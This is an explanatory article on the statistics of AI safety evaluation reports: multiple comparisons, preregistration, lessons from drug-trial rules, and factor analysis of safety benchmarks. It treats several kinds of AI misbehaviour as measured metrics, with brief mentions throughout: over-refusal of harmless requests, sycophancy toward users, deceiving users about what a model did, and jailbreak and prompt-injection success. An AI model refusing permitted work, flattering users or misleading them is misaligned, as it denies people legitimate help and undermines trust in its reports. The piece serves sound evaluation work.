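# Reporting AI safety evaluations across many correlated metrics

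## Why a long list of safety metrics misleads

A company that releases a new language model usually publishes a safety report, often called a "system card", and much of that report compares the new model with an older one on a set of metrics. A metric is one reported safety measure, such as the share of harmful requests that a model complies with, or the share of harmless requests that it refuses (over-refusal). A report can have dozens of metrics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has many separate scores, including ones for six areas of risk to users under 18, harmful requests that combine text and images, jailbreaks (prompts that attackers write to get past a model's refusals) and prompt injection (instructions that attackers hide in web pages or files for a model to come across).

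A model often does well on one safety metric and worse on another. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that, in tests of cyber-related coding work, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. In September it reported the opposite pattern for Claude Mythos 5.1, which rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics but responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Whoever summarizes such results still has to judge whether the new model is safer.

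Drug trials have the same problem. A trial of a heart drug may count deaths, strokes and heart attacks, which are called "endpoints" and correspond to metrics, and the drug can look good on one of them by luck. Regulators in the United States and Europe have written rules for this, and AI evaluators can borrow much from them.

### Models A and B

The models and numbers in this example are fictitious. A developer runs an old model, A, and a new model, B, through the same eight evaluations. On all eight metrics, a lower number is better.

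| Metric | What the developer counts | B against A | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful compliance | Plainly harmful requests that the model carries out | Better | 0.004 |
| Jailbreak success | Jailbreak attempts that work | Better | 0.011 |
| Prompt-injection success | Hidden instructions that the model follows | Better | 0.030 |
| Over-refusal | Harmless requests that the model refuses | Worse | 0.020 |
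| Sycophancy | Answers that flatter users or go along with their mistakes | Better | 0.045 |
| Deception | Answers that mislead users about what the model did or found | Better | 0.24 |
| Self-harm replies | Unsafe replies to users who mention self-harm | Better | 0.38 |
| Severe-harm assistance | Attempts to get real help with, say, a biological weapon that succeed | Worse: 5 in 1,000 against 2 in 1,000 | About 0.26 |

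B looks better on six metrics and worse on two. Five of the p-values fall below the usual cut-off of 0.05, four for improvements and one for the rise in over-refusal. From this table, B's developer could claim that B improves on six of eight safety metrics, that it is significantly better on four, and that it shows no significant increase in severe-harm assistance. All three claims match the numbers, but whether they are fair to the reader depends on what a p-value means and how to interpret it when it is one of eight.

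### One metric, one test

In the bottom row, A and B each faced 1,000 attempts, and B gave way three more times than A. The models may really differ, or the gap may be due to chance in which prompts the developer used and which answers the models produced. A statistical test starts by assuming that chance alone explains the gap and that A and B give way equally often in the long run. This assumption is called the null hypothesis.

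If the null hypothesis were true, repeated runs would still produce differences, typically of about 2.6 per 1,000 attempts. Statisticians call this typical size the standard error. The observed difference, 3 per 1,000, is 1.14 times as large, and this ratio is the test statistic. Chance alone would produce a ratio at least this far from zero, in either direction, about 26% of the time, so the two-sided p-value is 0.26.

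The calculation of a p-value assumes that there is no difference, so it can't also give the probability of that assumption. A p-value of 0.004 therefore does not mean that B has a 99.6% chance of being better. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) list this misreading first among the 25 in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. More important for long lists, they point out that the calculation assumes a great deal besides the null hypothesis, including that nobody chose to present the result because its p-value was small.

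Alpha is the false positive rate the evaluator is willing to accept, usually 5% for a two-sided test. The evaluator sets alpha before seeing any data and calls a result "statistically significant" if its p-value is at most alpha. With alpha at 5%, the evaluator will find a significant difference about one time in twenty on a metric where the two models are truly the same.

A confidence interval gives more than a yes-or-no result because it shows the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. For severe-harm assistance, the 95% interval runs from about 2 fewer successes per 1,000 attempts to about 8 more, though this is an approximation because there were so few successes. The 95% describes the method, meaning that if evaluators computed such intervals many times and their assumptions held, 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. Any single interval either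 contains it or doesn't. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found that a high proportion of respondents overstate how certain they can be that an interval holds the true value, but that intervals lead to fewer mistakes than significance tests alone.

Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size if that difference is real. Suppose model B's true rate of severe-harm assistance is 5 in 1,000 and model A's is 2 in 1,000. With 1,000 attempts per model, a test at the 5% significance level would detect this difference only about one time in five.

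Low power can produce a mix of significant and non-significant results even when the true improvements are similar across metrics. Researchers often aim for 80% power. If a new model had improved on eight metrics, each tested independently with 80% power, all eight improvements would be significant in only 17% of reports (0.8⁸). So a significant improvement on jailbreaks and a non-significant one on deception do not show that B improved only on jailbreaks.

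### Eight metrics, eight tests

Now suppose that B is no different from A on anything. One test at an alpha of 5% has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. Two independent tests both find nothing with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, so the chance of at least one false positive has nearly doubled. Vickerstaff, Omar and Ambler (2019), in *Methods to adjust for multiple comparisons*, give it as 0.098. With m independent tests the chance that all of them find nothing is (1 − alpha)^m, and the chance of at least one false positive is whatever remains:

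1 − (1 − alpha)^m

Dorothy Bishop (2023), in *Using multiple outcomes in intervention studies*, calculates that this chance of a false finding is 26.5% for six outcomes. It is 34% for the eight metrics of models A and B, 64% for twenty metrics and 87% for forty, so a report on forty metrics would probably include at least one "significant" difference even if the models did not differ. This increase in the chance of a false finding, when any of several results could be used to claim success, is called multiplicity.

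The figures in the drug literature look lower. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) gives about 7% for three independent endpoints and about 22% for ten. It uses the same formula but counts only false findings in the drug's favor. A two-sided test at 5% splits its errors evenly between false benefit and false harm, so the chance of a false benefit is 2.5% on one endpoint and 1 − 0.975^10, or about 22%, on at least one of ten. Counted this way, the eight-metric comparison has an 18% chance of at least one false improvement. Either count is legitimate, as long as the reader knows which one is used.

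All of this assumes independence, and safety metrics are rarely independent. A model that refuses more readily will probably do so on both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks. To see what correlation does, we can build each of the eight test statistics from two numbers: F, which all eight share, and e, which is specific to that metric. Both come from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

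test statistic = √0.6 × F + √0.4 × e

Any two statistics built like this have a correlation of 0.6. (Bishop uses the same kind of recipe to simulate correlated outcomes.) A result is significant when its statistic lies beyond 1.96 in either direction. For any one value of F, the only things still varying are the eight private numbers, which are independent, so the multiplication from before works again. If F happens to be 0, the chance that none of the eight statistics passes 1.96 is 98%. If F is 2, it is 9%. What remains is to average over every value of F, giving each the weight that the bell curve gives it:

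1 − ∫ [Φ((1.96 − √0.6 f) / √0.4) − Φ((−1.96 − √0.6 f) / √0.4)]^8 φ(f) df ≈ 0.22

Here φ is the height of the bell curve at f, and Φ is the area under it to the left of a given point. The answer, about 22%, is well below 34% but more than four times the 5% the evaluator meant to accept.

Correlation does not change the average number of false positives, which is 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 per report. With correlated tests, fewer reports contain any false positives, but those that do contain more of them. The average among these reports is about 1.2 when the tests are independent and about 1.8 when their correlation is 0.6.

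Evaluators commonly limit false positives using one of two error rates. Both apply to a family, the set of tests whose false positives the evaluator controls together because they support the same claim or group of claims. The family-wise error rate, such as the 34% and the 22% above, is the probability of at least one false positive in the family. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the significant results, counted as zero if there are none. The false discovery rate is more lenient when many differences are real. An evaluator who declares 40 differences among 200 metrics might accept two false positives, but even one counts as a failure under the family-wise error rate. If no difference is real, the two rates are equal, because every significant result is then a false positive.

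### Three separate errors

Multiplicity in the strict sense leads to one kind of error, claiming progress that didn't happen. B's improvement on sycophancy may be an example. Its p-value of 0.045 would count as significant in a study that tested only sycophancy. But if nothing had changed between A and B, the chance that at least one of eight independent tests would give a p-value of 0.045 or lower is 31%. For the direct harmful compliance result, with a p-value of 0.004, the same calculation gives 3%. That improvement is therefore hard to attribute to luck, but luck could easily explain the one on sycophancy.

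A developer can also count one change several times, even though every p-value may be sound. Suppose the developer's only change from A to B was training it to refuse more. Direct harmful compliance would fall, jailbreaks and prompt injections would probably succeed less often, and over-refusal would rise. The table would show three real improvements and one real worsening, all from the same cause, so "B is safer in three ways" would be a poor description of the change. The European drug agency, then called EMEA, set a rule for the same problem in medicine. *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002) gives the example of patients with schizophrenia whose depression improves as they go into remission. The drug's maker can't make a separate claim that the drug treats depression, because that improvement is a direct consequence of the other one.

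Overlap between metrics also makes a count of significant results misleading. If nothing had changed and the eight tests were independent, roughly 1.5 reports in 100,000 would show five or more significant results. With a correlation of 0.6 between the test statistics, about 1.2 in 100 would, which is still unusual but some 800 times as likely. A reader who sees five small p-values in a column cannot tell from them whether the tests are independent or correlated.

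Missing a harm is a separate problem, and readers who care about catastrophic misuse will probably find the bottom row of the table the most worrying.

B gave severe help two and a half times as often as A, but the difference isn't significant because the evaluation was unlikely to detect one that large. The FDA's guidance warns that failing to reject a null hypothesis doesn't make it true, and that a small sample can be the reason for the failure. Reports still commonly describe a worsening as not significant. In the image tests for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that results generally improved on the previous model and that the worsening on hate "is not statistically significant". That is compatible with no change or with a real worsening that the test was too small to establish. A confidence interval would show how large a worsening remains possible.

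A stricter significance threshold helps prevent false claims of progress, but on a severe-harm metric its main effect is to make a real increase even harder to detect. An evaluator worried about false positives across eight metrics might divide alpha by eight and require a p-value below about 0.006 on each. If the true rate of severe-harm assistance rose from 2 to 5 in 1,000, this correction would cut the chance of detecting the rise from about 20% to about 5%.

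What B's developer may claim depends a good deal on how freely it could choose which result to emphasize. According to EMEA, running several analyses inflates the rate of false conclusions only when someone can pick the most favorable result. If the developer wrote down before running any evaluations that the case for B would rest on direct harmful compliance, then 0.004 is the result of a single test, and m in the formula is 1. If the developer instead ran all eight evaluations and then chose which result to emphasize, the table would look the same, but 0.004 would be the smallest of eight p-values.

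## Decide the claim before seeing the results

With eight metrics, "B is safer than A" can mean that B is better on at least one metric, on all of them, or on an overall score. All three claims use the same eight evaluations, but the chance of making a false claim differs a lot between them.

### Better on one, on all, or overall

If one improvement is enough, the developer needs a correction to bring the 18% chance of at least one false improvement down to 2.5%. FDA gives the example of a burn drug that might close wounds faster or reduce scarring. Nobody knows before the trial which it will do, and either would be worth having, so the trial can succeed on either endpoint and has to correct for testing both.

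A developer who wants to claim that a model is better on every metric can test each one at the usual 5% level, with no correction. In another of FDA's examples, a migraine drug has to relieve both the headache and whichever other symptom bothers the patient most, such as nausea. Suppose model B has really improved on seven metrics and hasn't changed on deception. "Better on all eight" is then false, but the developer will claim it only if the deception test favors B by luck, which happens at most 2.5% of the time. If B had failed to improve on other metrics too, those tests would also have to favor B by luck, so a false claim would be no more likely.

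Requiring every test to succeed reduces overall power. If two independent tests each have 80% power, the chance that both succeed is 64% (0.8 × 0.8). With eight independent tests it is the 17% given earlier, but it rises to about 47% if the test statistics have a correlation of 0.6. To get back to 80% with eight independent metrics, each test would need about 97% power, which takes nearly twice as many prompts per metric. Some people have suggested relaxing alpha to 6% or 7% on each endpoint instead. FDA does not accept this, because the trial has to show an effect on each of those endpoints and a looser test would leave more doubt about each one.

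For a claim about overall safety, the developer can combine the eight metrics into one score and run one test, so no correction for multiple comparisons is needed. This works only if the developer chooses the formula before seeing the results. Someone who tries five sets of weights and reports the best result has five chances of a false positive. Even a sensible average can also hide a serious decline on one metric.

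Counting improvements is weaker than any of these. "B improves on six of eight metrics" can be true even if no result is significant. If A and B were identical and the metrics independent, B would still score better on six or more about 14% of the time (37 of the 256 equally likely patterns of wins and losses). If the metrics had a correlation of 0.6, this would happen about 36% of the time.

### The rules for drug trials

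FDA lists its October 2022 guidance as final. The final text is about half as long as the 2017 draft, according to Citeline's *US FDA Guidance Aims To Tackle Challenges In Multi-Endpoint Trials*. The guidance is advisory, so a drug maker may take another approach that satisfies the law.

The European agency now called EMA adopted its *Points to Consider* in September 2002 and began to plan a replacement ten years later, with its *Concept paper on the need for a guideline on multiplicity issues* (2012). A draft guideline followed in 2017, as Taylor (2017) reported that April in *European Regulatory Roundup*. EMA's *Draft consolidated 3-year rolling work plan for the Methodology Working Party* (2025), dated December 1, still lists the revision as ongoing work and schedules a workshop on multiplicity for 2026. EMA does not seem to have adopted a new version since, so the 2002 document, rather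 than the 2017 draft, appears to remain in force.

FDA and EMEA both sort endpoints by what the trial will use them for. Primary endpoints decide whether the trial has met its objective. Secondary endpoints can support further claims, but EMEA allows this only if the trial has met its primary objective and the plan included those claims. All other endpoints are exploratory, and FDA asks for no correction on them because researchers generally don't base conclusions on them. FDA wants the false positive rate controlled across primary and secondary endpoints together, and it advises drug makers to keep the secondary list short. Each added endpoint makes the correction stricter or, if the trial tests endpoints in a fixed order, moves another endpoint later in that order.

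The primary endpoint isn't always the most important one. Some cancer trials make time to disease progression primary and overall survival secondary, because an effect on progression is often larger and shows up sooner. Similarly, severe-harm assistance is the most important metric in the table for A and B, but it is a poor choice for proving progress because A's 2 successes in 1,000 attempts leave almost no room to show an improvement. It still has to count in the decision about B, under the separate rules for detecting harm.

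### Choices other than the metric

EMEA objects to the freedom to pick the most favorable result, which a developer has even with a single metric. Its examples are researchers who try two statistical methods on the same data, or who let one test decide which method to use for the main comparison. EMEA warns that such opportunities are often subtle and recommends against these procedures even where there seems to be no room for choice. Extra analyses that only check whether the main result holds up need no correction.

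AI evaluators have more of these choices than most trial statisticians. They choose the prompts, the number of attempts, the model that grades the answers, the version of the new model to test and how to handle refusals. *Preregistration* means recording such decisions in a dated, usually public plan before the study. The template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) includes a rule for refused and malformed answers, because a researcher could exclude them, retry them, fill them in or count them as a separate category.

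The rule for counting refusals can reverse a result. Suppose the deception evaluation asks each model 1,000 questions. A declines 50 and gives 110 misleading answers, while B declines 250 and gives 94. If the developer counts refusals as not misleading, the rates are 11.0% for A and 9.4% for B, so B looks better (p = 0.24, as in the first table). If the developer drops refusals, the rates are 11.6% and 12.5%, and B looks worse. Either rule is defensible, because users who got a refusal were not misled, but B may be no more honest when it does answer. The developer has to pick one before knowing which favors B.

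### Which tests belong in one family

The harder choice is which tests to correct together. B's p-value on jailbreaks was 0.011. If the developer divides alpha by the number of tests, this result passes in a family of four, where the threshold is 0.0125, and fails in a family of five, where it is 0.01. Adding a fifth test would therefore change the conclusion about jailbreak resistance from "improved" to "not shown", even if A and B stayed the same.

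It is best to define a family of results by starting from the claim and including every result that the developer could have used to make it. Suppose a report has five chapters of eight metrics each, and the evaluator holds the family-wise error rate at 5% within each chapter. If nothing has changed and the chapters are independent, the report has a 23% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95⁵). That is acceptable if each chapter supports its own claim and readers use it separately, but if the developer can lead the summary with whichever chapter came out best, all forty metrics belong to one family.

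A family can also be too large. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, which examines SycEval, a test of whether models abandon correct answers when a user objects. They suspected that details of the prompts, such as where the instruction about answer format appears, affected the results. Moving that instruction from the user's objection to the original question made one small model give in 19 percentage points more often and another 8 points less often. The difference between the two shifts had a p-value of 0.0059.

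Whether that counts as significant depends on which tests are grouped into the family. The researchers used Holm's correction, which starts by dividing alpha by the number of tests and relaxes the threshold after each significant result. They tried it on three groupings.

| Family | Number of tests | Threshold for this result | Significant at p = 0.0059? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main hypotheses | 6 | 0.0167 | Yes |
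| All tests in the instruction-position experiment | 13 | 0.0042 | No |
| All comparisons outside one follow-up experiment | 41 | 0.0021 | No |

They adopted the family of six. They argue that using the largest family would count a repeat of an experiment as a new test and give a routine check as much weight as a main claim. This is reasonable, but a researcher who wanted to protect a favorite result would make the same argument. Readers can rule out that motive only if the choice of family was recorded before the p-values were recorded.

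Gupta and colleagues report that the choice of family changes the verdict on one result, but their tables contain a second. On one model, the effect of raising the objection before rather than after the answer has a p-value of 0.0162, which passes in the family of six and fails in the family of 41. The family of six also omits a comparable, non-significant timing test on another model. Adding it would not change either verdict, though the second result would pass only narrowly, at 0.0162 against a threshold of 0.0167.

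Registering a family of tests in advance helps, but researchers can still depart from it. In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, Cochran (2026) tried to replicate the finding that a language model's final answer is more likely to be right if the model's uncertainty about it falls at every reasoning step. On August 29, 2026, before any of the main runs, Cochran registered a plan that called for Holm's correction over a named family, but the analysis code omitted the correction. An earlier revision of the paper then applied Holm to sixteen tests across all the models, which treated secondary replications as primary and dropped a hypothesis from the plan.

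Cochran later went back to the registered family of hypotheses, and no verdict changed. All four p-values were thousands of times smaller than their thresholds, and the fifth hypothesis, which the plan judged by a confidence interval, also passed. Readers can see this, and the gaps in the plan, only because the plan was registered. The plan did not say whether one hypothesis tested on two datasets counted as one test or two. It also had no rule for tied scores, so Cochran at first reported the fifth hypothesis as a null result.

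### When researchers switch endpoints

Someone also needs to compare the plan with the final report. In medicine, many countries legally require researchers to register trials and their endpoints in advance, but researchers still often report different endpoints.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals endorsed a standard under which trial reports must cover every planned endpoint and declare any changes. The trials had planned 97 primary endpoints, and the published articles correctly reported 74 of them (76%). For secondary endpoints the figure was 450 of 818 (55%). The articles also contained 365 endpoints that were not in the plans, without telling readers that they were new. (Other counts from the same project are in circulation. *Influence of peer review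 on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* gives 357 silent additions.)

Goldacre and colleagues counted a switched endpoint as correctly reported if the article openly declared the switch. Even by this lenient standard, 58 of the 67 trials needed a correction letter. The team sent all 58, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. The *New England Journal* replied that it used its own judgment about which endpoints to report.

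These counts don't show that researchers switched to make a drug look better, and the team did not examine motives. But they cite an earlier review in which eight studies checked whether switching favored statistically significant results. It did in half of the trials. The reviewers thought this was probably an underestimate, because they often couldn't see all the endpoints that a trial had measured.

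Readers of AI safety reports often have no plan to check the results against. AI research venues did not require preregistration when *Reproducibility* (2025) argued that they should. Reporting standards have begun to include it. The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers whether developers publicly recorded an evaluation's scope, intended claims and rules for excluding tasks before building it.

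### When the evaluations change every week

Many AI evaluators would object that their work isn't like a drug trial. Attackers invent new jailbreaks, developers update models constantly, and an evaluation from March may be too easy by June. Much of the most useful safety testing is also exploratory, with testers looking for failures nobody thought to put in a plan. *Reproducibility* also cites a survey in which researchers said preregistration could add stress and make projects longer, although they recommended it overall.

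An evaluator can write a plan for a model that doesn't exist yet, so the speed of change is less of an obstacle than it seems. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) did this in a study of p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives the desired result. The researchers first developed their method on 14 existing models. On March 25, 2026, they registered the datasets, 11 configurations, the rules for reading and excluding outputs, and the thresholds. They then ran the confirmatory test on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model released after that date, and treated results from five later models as exploratory.

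Planning is harder when developers keep improving a system while they test it. A developer that runs the same jailbreak prompts on ten versions of B and releases the best one has had ten chances to succeed, even with one metric. In *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system that writes and revises personalized content, the researchers used all their early cases only for diagnosis. They then fixed the formal dataset, the scoring rules and the stopping point, limited how often they could modify the system, and recorded every failed attempt. Once they had seen results on the formal dataset, they could not tune the system on it and then present it as fresh evidence. An AI developer could similarly reserve a set of prompts for the final comparison.

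Evaluators can still explore, but they are restricted in what they can say about the results. Testing fifteen versions of a prompt is often a legitimate part of designing an experiment, as *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* points out, but readers should know that it happened. The FDA says a drug's label should not present an analysis from outside the plan in a way that implies a statistically rigorous conclusion. For B's sycophancy result (p = 0.045), the developer could write: "B gave fewer sycophantic answers in this test. This was one of eight metrics, and we had not planned a claim about it." It could not write "B is less sycophantic than A", at least until a new test confirmed it.

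### A plan for models A and B

The plan for A and B can fit on one page. It uses two guardrail metrics, and the developer must show that B is not materially worse on either before claiming any improvement. The developer dates the plan and stores it where it can't be edited before running the final evaluations.

| Item | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | B carries out fewer plainly harmful requests than A, with no material increase in severe-harm assistance or over-refusal. |
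| Models | A as users have it now, and the version of B chosen for release. If B changes, we repeat every evaluation on new prompts. |
| Primary metric | Direct harmful compliance, with a two-sided test at 5%. |
| Guardrail metrics | Severe-harm assistance and over-refusal. For each, we state the largest increase we will tolerate, as a number. |
| Secondary metrics | Jailbreak success and prompt-injection success. We test these only if B passes on the primary metric and both guardrails, and we hold the family-wise error rate for the two at 5%. |
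| Exploratory metrics | Sycophancy, deception and self-harm replies. We publish the results with confidence intervals and claim no improvement. |
| Scoring | The prompts, the number of attempts, and the grading model with its version and instructions. Refusals stay in the total and count as answers that did not mislead. |
| Record | Every pilot run and every change to this plan, with dates and reasons. |

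B has to pass on the primary metric and both guardrails, so the developer doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons across those three tests. Each test still needs enough statistical power, and 1,000 attempts will probably be too few for severe-harm assistance.

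## Find out how far the metrics overlap

The plan for A and B specifies which results count, but several of those results may reflect one change, such as a greater tendency to refuse. The developer can check for this overlap using the correlations between metrics, as long as it distinguishes two kinds of correlation.

Scores can correlate across models. A model that refuses most plainly harmful requests usually resists jailbreaks well too, so models will rank in a similar order on both metrics. Sampling errors can also correlate. If a developer scores sycophancy and deception from the same 1,000 conversations, and a model happens to do unusually well in them, it will look better than it is on both metrics.

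### Correlated scores and correlated errors

Correlation across models can make one change look like eight improvements, but it does not alter the false positive rate for two fixed models. Suppose A and B behave identically and each of the eight evaluations has its own prompts. The sampling errors in the eight comparisons are then independent, so the chance of at least one false positive is 34%, even if the metrics correlate at 0.9 across the models on a public leaderboard. The lower figure of 22% applies only if the errors correlate at 0.6. An evaluator who relaxes the significance threshold because of leaderboard correlations will accept more false positives than intended.

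To estimate the correlation between errors, the developer needs results for individual prompts. For each conversation that it scored for both sycophancy and deception, it subtracts A's score from B's on each metric. The correlation between these two sets of differences is the correlation between the errors of the two comparisons. Adding prompts shrinks both errors but leaves their correlation the same. If the two metrics share only half their prompts, the correlation is half as large. Some corrections for multiple testing account for this correlation by resampling the prompts.

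In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) had 13 open models answer each prompt once and deliberately gave every answer to the same five scorers. This suited their question because any difference between two scorers had to come from the scoring, not from luck in the answers. In a comparison of A and B, the same design could make one lucky batch of answers look like five separate improvements.

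Scores can also be precise without correlating across models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied safety benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. When they resampled the questions within a benchmark, the old and new rankings of the models correlated at 0.97 or more. But the correlations between the three benchmarks that most models completed ranged from −0.33 to +0.30. Luck in the choice of questions therefore probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

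All this assumes that the claim is about A and B themselves. If the developer claims that its new training method makes models safer, A and B are single examples of what the old and new methods produce. Training B again from a different random start might give a model that refuses a little more or less, which would shift several metrics together. Correlation across models then does affect the false positive rate, and a test that accounts only for random variation in the prompts will understate the uncertainty.

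### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis is a way to find a few hidden traits that could explain the correlations among many scores. The researcher starts with a table with a row for each model and a column for each metric, then calculates the correlation between every pair of columns, which is 28 pairs for eight metrics.

Next, the researcher assumes that each score is a weighted sum of a few hidden factors, plus a part unique to that metric. Statisticians call the weights "loadings". With one factor, the correlation between two metrics should equal the product of their loadings. Metrics with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72, or at −0.72 if one of the loadings is negative. The software finds the loadings whose products best match the 28 observed correlations. If large differences remain with one factor, the researcher tries two, then three.

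(The formula √0.6 × F + √0.4 × e from the first section has the same form. There F was luck that eight tests shared, whereas here it would be a trait that differs between models.)

Each extra factor improves the fit, so the researcher needs a rule for when to stop adding them. A common rule is parallel analysis, which generates random tables of the same size and keeps only the factors stronger than those in the random tables. Finally, the researcher names each factor after the metrics that load on it. The name is an interpretation, because several names can fit the same metrics. If harmful compliance and jailbreak success load on one factor, the researcher could call it "caution" or "recognizing harm", and the calculation gives no basis for choosing between them.

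### Effective dimensionality

A simpler calculation uses the eigenvalues of the correlation table to give a single number for the overlap. Each eigenvalue measures how much the models vary along one of several uncorrelated directions. For eight metrics on a common scale, the eigenvalues add up to 8.

effective dimensionality = (sum of eigenvalues)² / (sum of squared eigenvalues)

If the eight metrics are uncorrelated, every eigenvalue is 1 and the result is 64/8 = 8. If they are perfectly correlated, one eigenvalue is 8, the rest are 0, and the result is 64/64 = 1. If every pair correlates at 0.6, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + 7 × 0.6 = 5.2 and the other seven are 1 − 0.6 = 0.4:

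8² / (5.2² + 7 × 0.4²) = 64 / 28.16 ≈ 2.3

So the eight metrics vary about as much as 2.3 unrelated ones would. An evaluator can get the 2.3 in a spreadsheet, without computing eigenvalues, by dividing 64 by the sum of the 64 squared correlations in the table (including the eight 1s on the diagonal).

A single shared factor is enough to produce correlations of 0.6 between all the metrics, so the effective dimensionality of 2.3 is not a count of traits. The remaining 1.3 comes from variation specific to each metric, which may be useful information or noise. Effective dimensionality also ignores the signs of the correlations. It would still be 2.3 if over-refusal correlated at −0.6 with the other seven metrics instead of +0.6, although a model would then tend to get worse on over-refusal as it improved on the rest.

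The measured overlap also depends on how many models the evaluator tests. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) gives a baseline for scores with no structure: the number of metrics times the number of models, divided by their sum. With eight metrics and ten models, that is 80/18, or about 4.4. Eight unrelated metrics would therefore seem to overlap a good deal if the evaluator had tested only ten models.

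Sha and Zhao applied the measure to 22 benchmarks, most of which test capabilities such as coding or mathematics. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of 4,576 models, has six scores but an effective dimensionality of only about 1.7. Its scores for reasoning puzzles and exam questions correlate at 0.96, and removing the exam score changes the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02. Averaging all six scores counts nearly the same ranking twice, which is one reason the leaderboard's winner can change with the weights.

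Sha and Zhao treat the number as a screening tool because it can be far too high when each answer is marked either right or wrong. The number was 29 for the coding benchmark BigCodeBench, but only about eight of the benchmark's dimensions stood out from shuffled data.

### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

Capability benchmarks overlap heavily. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor analysis of ten such benchmarks across 156 models, in which a single factor explains 75% of the variance. Safety benchmarks overlap less consistently.

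Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 models to 5,255 prompts in eight safety benchmarks. Item response theory comes from educational testing. It treats each prompt as an exam question and estimates the chance that a model gives the response the benchmark rewards:

probability of the rewarded response = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

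Here θ is the model's ability and b is the difficulty of the prompt. When θ equals b, the probability is one half. The discrimination a sets how steeply the probability rises around that point. A prompt that separates cautious models from reckless ones has a high a and counts for more than one on which both kinds do about equally well.

The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark and ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors themselves.

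| Factor | Benchmark | Rewarded response | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Refusing a harmful request | Language model |
| Refusal strictness | SORRY-Bench | Refusing a harmful request | Fine-tuned language model |
| Refusal strictness | AHB | Refusing a harmful request | Language model |
| Refusal strictness (opposite end) | OR-Bench-Hard | Answering a harmless request | Language model |
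| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | A truthful answer | Similarity to reference answers |
| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer | Refusing a harmful request | Classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Refusing a harmful request | Text matching |
| Contextual harm | Health-ORSC | A safe answer to a health request | Text matching |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench nearly duplicate each other (correlation 0.89). Refusal strictness and truthfulness are almost unrelated (0.01), so a developer can't infer one from the other.

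The number of factors is less certain than the percentages suggest. One version of parallel analysis supported three factors, but another supported two, and so did one criterion in a separate analysis of the individual prompts. The researchers consider it well established only that there are at least two. The factors also don't group the benchmarks by their stated purposes. Five of the eight benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, and those five are spread across all three factors. The "contextual harm" factor may partly reflect the scoring method, since AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks that use text matching.

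### Refusal against over-refusal

Scores on OR-Bench-Hard, the over-refusal test, have correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 with scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often.

To see why, suppose a model gives each request a risk score and refuses everything above a cut-off of 2. Harmless requests get scores around 0 and harmful ones around 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. The model then complies with 2.3% of harmful requests and refuses 2.3% of harmless ones. A developer can reduce the rate of compliance with harmful requests in two ways.

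| Model | Complies with harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original: cut-off at 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Stricter: cut-off lowered to 1.8 | 1.4% | 3.6% |
| Better at telling requests apart: harmful scores around 4.4, cut-off at 2.2 | 1.4% | 1.4% |

The stricter model and the more discerning one have the same rate of harmful compliance, and only the over-refusal rate distinguishes them. The report should therefore keep over-refusal even if it closely tracks harmful compliance, and readers should consider B's rise in over-refusal when interpreting its other gains.

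Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found the same trade-off in a different set of 53 models. They tested whether one hidden trait could predict a model's answers on two benchmarks as well as two separate traits could. The score they used for prediction gained 0.021 from separate traits when both benchmarks tested refusal and 0.010 when both tested over-refusal. When one tested refusal and the other over-refusal, the gain was 0.062, more than for any other pairing of topics. (Part of the reason is that their single-trait model can't represent two scores that move in opposite directions.)

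The trade-off isn't universal. Wang and colleagues compared over-refusal with safety on AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, and found essentially no correlation among 17 models. With so few models, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an agent that lacks the skill to finish the tasks can score well without refusing any of them.

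### Why benchmarks with the same label disagree

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are nearly interchangeable, but most of the evidence suggests that safety benchmarks usually are not. Desai and colleagues gathered 56 benchmarks, 39 of them on safety, and grouped them by what their creators said they measured. They dropped eight that gave unreliable rankings and compared how the rest ranked models. Benchmarks of the same capability, such as reasoning, agreed fairly consistently. For benchmarks of refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content, correlations within a group were often close to zero or negative.

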